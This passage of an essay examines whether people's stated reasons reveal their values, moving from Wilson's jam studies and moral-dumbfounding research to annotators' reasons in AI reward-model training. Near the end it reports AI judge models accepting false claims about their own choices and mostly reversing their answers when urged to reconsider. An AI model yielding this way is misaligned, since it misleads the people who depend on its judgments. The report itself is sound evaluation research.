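Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper with Nisbett, later studied whether asking people for reasons changes their preferences. In 1991, he and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the average correlation was 0.11.

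The lower figure suggests that asking students for reasons changed their ratings. Wilson's explanation was that people list whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit the list. But the figure doesn't prove that analysing their reasons led students away from their real tastes, because the experts don't decide what a student should like.

His 1993 experiment with posters comes closer to measuring values, because he and his colleagues also checked how people felt later. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and they were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Analysing their reasons seems to have led them to a preference that didn't last. Both experiments used only a few dozen students, so large direct replications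 are needed to show how big either effect is.

If Wilson is right, people don't always come to value what they cite as a reason. A student might sincerely say that she chose a poster because it was funny, and this might be true, since she had just persuaded herself that funniness mattered. Her reason would then pass the test in Premise 4, but it would still be poor evidence of a value, because a few weeks later she would wish she had taken the Monet.

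### Taking the reason away

Haidt was more sceptical of stated reasons. He argued in 2001 that people reach a moral verdict first, then find reasons for it and use them mainly to persuade others. A reason chosen to persuade may reflect the audience more than the speaker. Someone who objects to a new road might talk about newts to an environmentalist and about house prices to a neighbour.

One way to test whether a verdict depends on a stated reason is to remove the reason and see whether the verdict changes. If a man condemns incest because of the danger of inbreeding, he should soften when he learns that pregnancy was impossible. If he doesn't, inbreeding wasn't the only reason for his verdict, though it may have been one of them. To show that a verdict has no support at all, the test would have to remove every reason the person has.

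Haidt and his colleagues tried something like this in 2000 with the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once and suffer no harm. The interviewer rebutted each objection by pointing to details of the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that Haidt's team interviewed 31 students, of whom 20% called the siblings' behaviour acceptable at first and 32% did by the end. The other 68% kept condemning it, and many eventually said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this state "moral dumbfounding".

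Royzman and colleagues suspected that the interviewer had stopped people from giving their reasons but not from believing them. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students generally believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (an average of 83), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

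In a second study, they interviewed 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings' behaviour, and none changed their mind after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. The average number of reasons they picked from a list of five fell from about 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of them at some point endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like a clear case of dumbfounding. Yet when the interviewer asked, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out this mismatch to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred.

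This is good evidence that Haidt's test did not remove people's reasons. It also shows that people can stop giving a reason they still believe, so an interviewer who argues too hard may lose evidence of their values.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, only 14 both accepted that the siblings were unharmed and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 still disapproved. When the researchers interviewed them, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and couldn't or wouldn't resolve the inconsistency.

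Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, but 39 of those students could not have counted as dumbfounded because the researchers had already credited them with a reason. Comparing those 39 with the other 14 is more informative. Based on the reported percentages, about 32 of the 39 students with a reason disapproved (82%), compared with 4 of the 14 without one (29%). We would expect this difference if the reasons mattered to people's verdicts, but also if people who find something wrong then assume that it must be harmful, which Royzman and colleagues accept can happen.

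### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that people can endorse a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" and means it, although he had already decided not to go.

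McHugh and colleagues gave the same story to 110 people. When asked how the siblings' behaviour could be wrong, 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers first excluded everyone who endorsed either of the reasons that Royzman's team had identified, which left 14 people, none of them dumbfounded. But this also excluded 12 of the 22 people who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong. Those 12 had endorsed a reason to condemn the behaviour without condemning it, so endorsing a reason is a poor guide to whether someone's verdict rests on it.

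McHugh and colleagues then excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and written it down when asked to explain their judgment. That left 52 people, of whom 8 (15%) were dumbfounded. In a second study, which also tested consistency, few people both endorsed and stated the idea that harm makes things wrong and also applied it consistently in other situations.

Their stricter rule has the opposite weakness. It treats people who can't put a reason into words as if they had none, though they too would say that they can't think of one. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, cites an experiment by Haidt and Björklund in which an extra mental task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments or how easily they could be persuaded. Haidt would say that they hadn't needed reasons to reach a verdict, but people with reasons would also find it harder to express them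 while doing something else.

*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) suggests that many people object to the risk the siblings took. We still condemn a drunk driver after learning that he got home safely and nobody was hurt, because he couldn't have known that in advance. In an experiment with 636 people, some read about three ways the behaviour could have caused harm, such as a failure of birth control. Others read about three harmless ways it could have gone differently, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. The table gives their average ratings of how wrong the behaviour was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

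| Story | After reading about possible harms | After reading about harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| First cousins who have sex | 5.04 | 4.57 |
| Lab assistant who eats human flesh | 6.46 | 6.11 |

Drawing attention to a reason can make a verdict slightly more severe. The possible harms may also have made the stories more disgusting. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who saw more risk in a story also felt more disgust, and their verdicts on the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61).

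Adding a reason is also different from taking one away. A better test would be to ask each person for her reason first, then show her one version of the story in which it plainly doesn't apply and another in which an irrelevant detail has changed. If her verdict softened only in the first version, it had depended at least partly on her reason.

### What counts and how much it counts

Suppose someone fails this test. She condemns Julie and Mark, citing inbreeding, then learns that pregnancy was impossible and condemns them just as strongly. Her stated reason made no difference to her verdict in this case. But she may still think that a risk of harming a child counts against doing something, and the test gives us no reason to doubt that she does.

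In Royzman's third study, 20 students defended their verdict by stating only a rule, such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong", which Haidt's team would have treated as a sign of dumbfounding. In a survey four weeks later, these students were more likely to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Even if their statements don't show how they reached their verdict, the statements may still reflect something about what they think makes an act wrong.

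Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A stated reason can be evidence of what a person considers a good reason even if it played no part in her choice. Stock reasons are weaker evidence than unusual ones, though. We learn less about a shopper from "it was good quality" than from "I can't wear anything with wool in it".

But Premise 4 is roughly right about how much a value matters compared with others. Saying that a short commute matters more to the tenant than good light usually means that it has more influence on which flats she takes. That is a claim about causes, and a false report of a cause can't support it. People's reports in the rental-home experiments were useful because they matched what had influenced their choices.

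Bortolotti's example of the company director shows how someone can endorse a standard without giving it much weight in her decisions. The director hires Tim over Arya and says that he was more confident and had more experience. In fact, the two were equal in both respects, and her bias decided the matter. She may sincerely think that confidence and experience are good reasons to hire someone. Arya could appeal to those standards in a complaint, and the director would have trouble disowning them. But it would be wrong to conclude that confidence carries great weight in the director's decisions, since the same bias may lead her to reject the next confident woman who applies.

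What people leave out is just as unreliable a guide to what they value. If sunlight won the tenant over, her failure to mention it doesn't mean she doesn't care about it. A friend helping her look for her next flat can reasonably count a short commute in a flat's favour, but he shouldn't send her to see a dark basement just because it's next door to her office.

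## Stated reasons as training data for AI systems

Developers of AI systems pay people, known as annotators, to say which of two outputs is better, then train a system to produce more of what the annotators preferred. Some researchers now also ask annotators for their reasons and use those in training. A system could then learn from confabulated reasons as readily as from accurate ones.

### Turning comparisons into scores

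In the simplest version of preference learning, an annotator reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better answer. *LLM Post-Training (2025)*, a survey of training methods, describes what happens next. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r, until its scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible. They usually connect scores to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

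P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A half the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 95% if it is 3 points higher. Developers then use the scores to train the system itself, or to pick the best of several outputs.

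Morris and colleagues used the same curve for choices between rental homes, but with a fixed list of attributes. A reward model for written answers has no such list, so it can use any feature of the text that helps it predict the choices.

The formula treats each choice as a slightly noisy measure of how good the annotator thinks the two answers are. According to *How Humans Help LLMs (2025)*, researchers have widely and "unconsciously" assumed that annotators' choices fit this formula.

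### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which output someone preferred but not which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the annotator sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the robot to take the large red one. A reward model can predict all these choices from colour alone. It may then favour the wrong box when the large one is blue and the small one is red, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this error.

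If the annotator adds "because it picks up the large box", the developer knows which feature to look for. Hwang and colleagues built a method called ReCouPLe to use such reasons. It represents each recorded robot movement as a list of numbers, the vector φ, and uses an existing language model to turn the description of the task into a vector θ and the annotator's reason into a vector ψ. The score of a movement is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

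φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part contributes to the score. During training, the method adjusts φ so that the part along the reason predicts the annotator's choice, while the remainder scores the two movements about equally. (A looser version only requires the first part to make more difference than the second.)

The method works because the same reason appears in different tasks. The phrase "the cube is larger" doesn't by itself show the reward model what a larger cube looks like. In one of the simulated tasks the larger cube was always red, and in another it was always blue. A direction that represented size would predict the choices in both tasks, while one that represented redness would predict the choices in the first and get the second backwards.

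To test this, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours after training. The table shows how often reward models then predicted the right choice. The last column gives the result for the better of the two versions of ReCouPLe.

| Test | Comparisons only | Comparisons and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 60% | 82% |
| Place the larger cube in a bin | 82% | 94% |
| Pick up the larger cube, using camera images | 17% | 71% |
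| Push a puck, background colours swapped | 37% | 79% |
| Push a puck past a wall, background colours swapped | 23% | 90% |
| A new task with no training comparisons | 55% | 66% |

These are large gains, but the reasons didn't help everywhere. When the researchers trained on four cube tasks together, accuracy on pulling the larger cube was 87% at best with ReCouPLe and 91% without reasons. A simpler way of adding the reasons, without the split, barely improved on comparisons alone in most of the cube tests. Annotators might not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 78% on picking up the cube and 94% on placing it.

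No annotator gave any of these reasons. In the cube tests, a program marked the movement with the larger cube as preferred and attached the reason "the cube is larger", or a paraphrase of it. In the puck tests, the simulator calculated the value of each movement by adding up components such as a firm grip and progress towards the goal. The researchers worked out how much each component j had contributed to the preferred movement's lead, Δⱼ, and drew a reason at random with probability

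P(reason j) = e^Δⱼ / Σₖ e^Δₖ.

Hwang and colleagues chose the formula for their simulated annotator to imitate people who usually cite the main factor and sometimes a lesser one. The annotator can name a minor factor, or occasionally one that counted slightly against the choice. But its reasons always depend on the real causes, unlike those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who praised the knit of identical stockings. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to collect.

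False reasons might make the method perform worse than no reasons would. Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers but say they chose the more accurate one. ReCouPLe would train the reward model to explain their choices along the direction for "accurate" and to remove the influence of everything else. The easiest way to do this might be to represent length in that direction. The reward model would then favour long answers, but to a developer who inspected it, accuracy would seem to explain the scores.

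### Reasons from real annotators

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did use reasons from people in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected annotations for 350 pairs of routes that a simulated off-road robot had taken around obstacles. For each pair, the annotator chose a route and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons.

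The researchers then trained the robot on the simulator's own reward plus the learned one. It reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% when they used the simulator's reward alone. This comparison measures the effect of the human feedback as a whole, so they also trained reward models with and without the reasons to isolate their effect. Adding reasons to the choices helped, but a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, which used no reasons, helped about as much. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by stabilizing a model trained on only 315 comparisons, rather than by revealing what people cared about.

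Researchers could check the reasons directly in this setting, because the simulator records how close each route came to an obstacle. They could see whether annotators who ticked "safe clearance" had chosen the route with more clearance, and whether those annotators would still choose it if both routes were equally safe.

The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), one group of annotators rated answers individually and another ranked them against each other, and both explained their judgments. Those who ranked answers wrote about the differences, for instance that the rejected one was "a bit unnatural", while those who rated them mostly wrote about what made each one good. Both kinds of reason could be true, because a question about differences draws attention to them. But a developer's picture of what people want will depend on which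 kind they train on.

### Justifying the answer one rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the Lund team's swap to this kind of work. He recruited 50 people through the research recruitment site Prolific and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI answers. The pairs came from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

After ten of the choices, participants had to write a justification on a new page. The page showed only one answer, under a heading that described it as the one they had selected as better. On four of these pages, it was the answer they had rejected. Each page appeared less than a second after the choice and did not label the answer "A" or "B".

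Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. Justifications for swapped answers were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write. But in a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any. As in the Tübingen experiments with photographs, some people may have noticed and said nothing, or worked it out later.

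Wu also checked which answer each justification described. AI models first sorted the justifications without knowing whether the participant had objected, and he then verified their decisions by hand. A further round with other AI models moved 13 justifications out of the group that described the wrong answer.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the answer selected | 18 | 9% |
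| Details from the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the answer the participant had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One of the 42 concerned the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that traced the name to Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" about that brightness. (Lucifer was a Latin name for Venus, so the statement is less wrong than it sounds, but it doesn't explain the name as well as the answer the participant had picked.)

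That detail can't have been the reason for the original choice, because it wasn't in the chosen answer. But a developer who kept only a summary of the justification, such as "accurate," would record a preference for accuracy and couldn't tell that the participant was praising an answer they hadn't chosen.

The results are better than the detection rate suggests. Of the 182 swaps that nobody pointed out, 69 led to justifications that matched the original choice. Wu sees these as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that these people had already decided what to write and didn't reread the page. Someone working quickly through 20 comparisons has little reason to check that a website recorded a click correctly. If so, they missed the swap because they relied on their memory of the choice, and their reasons deserve more trust than those of someone who studied the page. Only 23%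 of the unreported swaps clearly produced a reason taken from the wrong answer. The source of the 71 general remarks is unclear, and they would be of little use as training data even if sincere.

### What the swaps imply about the choices

Wu argues that the experiment casts doubt on annotators' choices as well as their reasons, because annotators who don't object to a swap leave behind a corrupted training signal. But participants in his procedure chose before the page changed, so the swap would not have affected a developer who kept the original click and discarded the written reason. Ordinary annotation also involves no swaps, and professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, as Wu notes. The experiment therefore discredits the written reasons directly, but the choices only indirectly, by suggesting that some people weren't firmly committed to what they chose.

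Another reason he gives to worry about the choices is that his participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But two people can disagree because they want different things from an answer. Researchers would have to ask the same person again to find out whether an individual's choice is stable.

In a separate experiment, Wu tested what happens to a reward model when many of the choices are wrong. He took about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them at random. He then trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The gap fell to half its normal size with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

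Developers might not notice, because they usually check how often a reward model ranks the right answer first. For the smaller model, that figure fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors shrink the gap between scores long before they change the order. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. If 10% of the labels are reversed, 90% still favor A, and the formula gives A a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With 30% reversed, A still ranks first, but its lead is only about 0.85. At 50%, the lead disappears.

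Errors can do more damage when they are concentrated on particular comparisons. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps, but much of it remained when he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. He points out that people are most prone to choice blindness when their preferences are weak, so real errors might cluster on close comparisons.

These experiments show what a given error rate would do, but they don't measure the actual rate, because Wu set the percentages himself. The 91% is the share of swaps that participants let pass, not the share of choices that were wrong, so comparing it with Wu's percentages doesn't show that annotation is already far beyond the danger point.

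Replacing people with AI judges creates other problems. Wu asked 15 models to compare answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always corrected him, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When he had the models first state their choice without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models also changed their choice when he reported it correctly but openly urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

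### Preferences made for the occasion

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) mainly propose asking the same person again. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer and illustrate each with cases in which one person scored the same chatbot reply more than once, on a scale up to 100.

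| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A preference put together when the question is asked | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task, or confusion about it | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47, 1 |
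| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 |

The idea of a constructed preference comes from research on decision making. People may choose one option but rate another higher, because choosing and rating bring different considerations to mind. Similarly, the annotator might call the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another, and both reasons could be accurate reports of what had moved her. A developer would still be unwise to treat either as a lasting view about how chatbots should discuss celebrities. So even if Premise 1 were false, and people always named the real causes of their choices, their reasons could be poor evidence of stable values.

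Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such pairs of scores, at least 15 points apart, in a public dataset called PRISM. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent scores, these numbers don't show how common each type is among all annotators' answers. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They attributed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk to non-attitudes, but a score of 10 for a friendly greeting could also be a slip of the mouse.

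They propose four checks for telling the types apart:

- **Time.** Does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
- **Wording.** Does she give similar answers to two versions of a question that mean the same thing?
- **Order.** Does her choice change when A and B switch places?
- **Related items.** Does she take a consistent position across questions about the same value?

For the check on wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

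People can disagree about whether two requests are equivalent. Annotators on average rated the first reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second, and some may have seen a real difference between them. In another pair, one request was for the degrees that senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold, and the other was for where its current chief executive went to college. Those are different questions, though neither is very harmful.

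The most striking figure in the paper is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This sounds as if nearly a fifth of the verdicts had depended on people who changed their minds. But the filter didn't use repeated questions. The researchers sorted requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

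inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings.

The consistency filter could remove some of the annotators who paid most attention to the differences between requests. An annotator who scores every request about self-harm near 90 counts as consistent, while one who carefully separates worried questions from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings and may count as inconsistent.

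Filtering out the less consistent annotators also removed people with milder views. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In a simulation with five annotators per request, using only the consistent half changed 17 verdicts and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

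The result shows that verdicts can depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, but not that verdicts from the filtered ratings are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

### When everyone gives the same reason

An annotator could pass all four checks and still give false reasons. If she always prefers the longer answer and always says it's more accurate, she will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues identify a similar gap, in which someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will also pass.

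As with the tenant's "close to work", the word "accuracy" is weak evidence if people often say it regardless. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Before reading the reason, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that accuracy drove the choice. When it did, annotators say so 90% of the time. Suppose they also say so 70% of the time when something else drove the choice. Then

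P(accuracy drove it | she says "accuracy") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%.

The stated reason changes the developer's estimate by only six percentage points. If annotators falsely cited accuracy only 20% of the time, the estimate would be 82%.

Developers often deal with unreliable answers by collecting more of them. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, such as careless clicks, because they tend to cancel out. It doesn't work when everyone makes the same mistake. Let q be the true share of choices that accuracy drove. With the first set of numbers, the share of annotators who say "accuracy" will be

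0.9q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.2q.

If accuracy drove 50% of choices but 80% of annotators cited it, a sample of 100 stated reasons would estimate the 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 with an error of 0.4 points. The larger sample would give the developer a more precise estimate of how often annotators cite accuracy, but it would not bring that estimate closer to the 50% of choices that accuracy drove.

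A developer who knew the 90% and 70% rates could work backwards from the 80% to the right answer. But if annotators cited accuracy for 80% of the choices it didn't drive, instead of 70%, the overall figure would be 80% even if accuracy had driven none of them. A developer who doesn't know these rates therefore can't tell from the stated reasons whether accuracy decided half the comparisons or none, and collecting more reasons of the same kind wouldn't help.

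Answer length could plausibly be an unspoken influence of this sort. Even when Wu trained the smaller reward model on unaltered labels, it tended to give slightly higher scores to longer answers (a correlation of 0.16). Annotators may favour length, or longer answers may often be better. The annotators' choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and the annotators may not know themselves.

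### Better ways to collect reasons

Researchers have suggested several ways to get more trustworthy data, but the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

**Repeated and reworded questions** are cheap and have revealed unstable answers in real annotation data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They estimate that including reworded versions would raise the total extra cost to 15% to 25%, and that a full retest after a week or two, with interviews and comparisons between groups, would add at least 50%. These checks can identify choices that a developer shouldn't rely on, but they can't show that the reason given for a stable choice is true.

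**Asking for weights on listed attributes** is the method with the best evidence that people can answer accurately, which comes from the studies of rental homes and films. An annotator could say how much she cared about accuracy, clarity, length and tone, and a developer could compare those weights with her choices over a hundred comparisons. The accuracy found for homes may not carry over to AI answers, whose qualities are harder to put in a table. The list also has to include the main influences on her choices. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Peng and colleagues, in which people say which features are relevant and then compare two items on each one. It depends on features that researchers have defined in advance, and Hwang and colleagues say such methods have been tested only in limited settings.

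Developers can also avoid asking annotators for reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI (2024)* derives general principles from annotators' choices, and people can then inspect those principles for biases. This removes the risk that an annotator will invent a reason, but the same choices can fit more than one principle. If the chosen answers are usually both longer and more accurate, both "prefer longer answers" and "prefer accurate answers" will fit.

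**Asking annotators for their criteria before they choose** would prevent them from tailoring the criteria to their choice. Wu recommends this but didn't test it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences (2026)* describes a working version in which annotators score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers side by side. The scores might not influence the comparison, or they might influence it too much, since Wilson's experiments with jam and posters suggest that analysing reasons can change a preference. A developer could test this by randomly assigning some annotators to choose first, then checking which group's choices were more stable a few weeks later.

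The most direct test of whether a stated reason caused a choice is to change the feature that the annotator named. If she says she chose an answer because it was accurate, researchers can show other annotators the same pair with a factual error added to that answer and its length unchanged. A second version could keep the facts and cut the length. If the cut changes how often people choose the answer but the error doesn't, "accurate" was a poor explanation of those choices. Hwang and colleagues used this method on reward models, rather than annotators, when they swapped the colours of the cubes.

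Such a test needs careful editing, since an added error may also make an answer less clear. It measures what influenced people's choices, not everything they value. An annotator who misses the error may care a lot about accuracy but not know enough to judge it. In that case, the developer should give her a reference source and keep her stated criterion.

Developers wouldn't need to test every comparison in this way. If they collected 400 reasons for choices in which accuracy turned out to make no difference, and 70% of them cited accuracy, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. They could then use this measured rate in place of the most important invented number in the example above.
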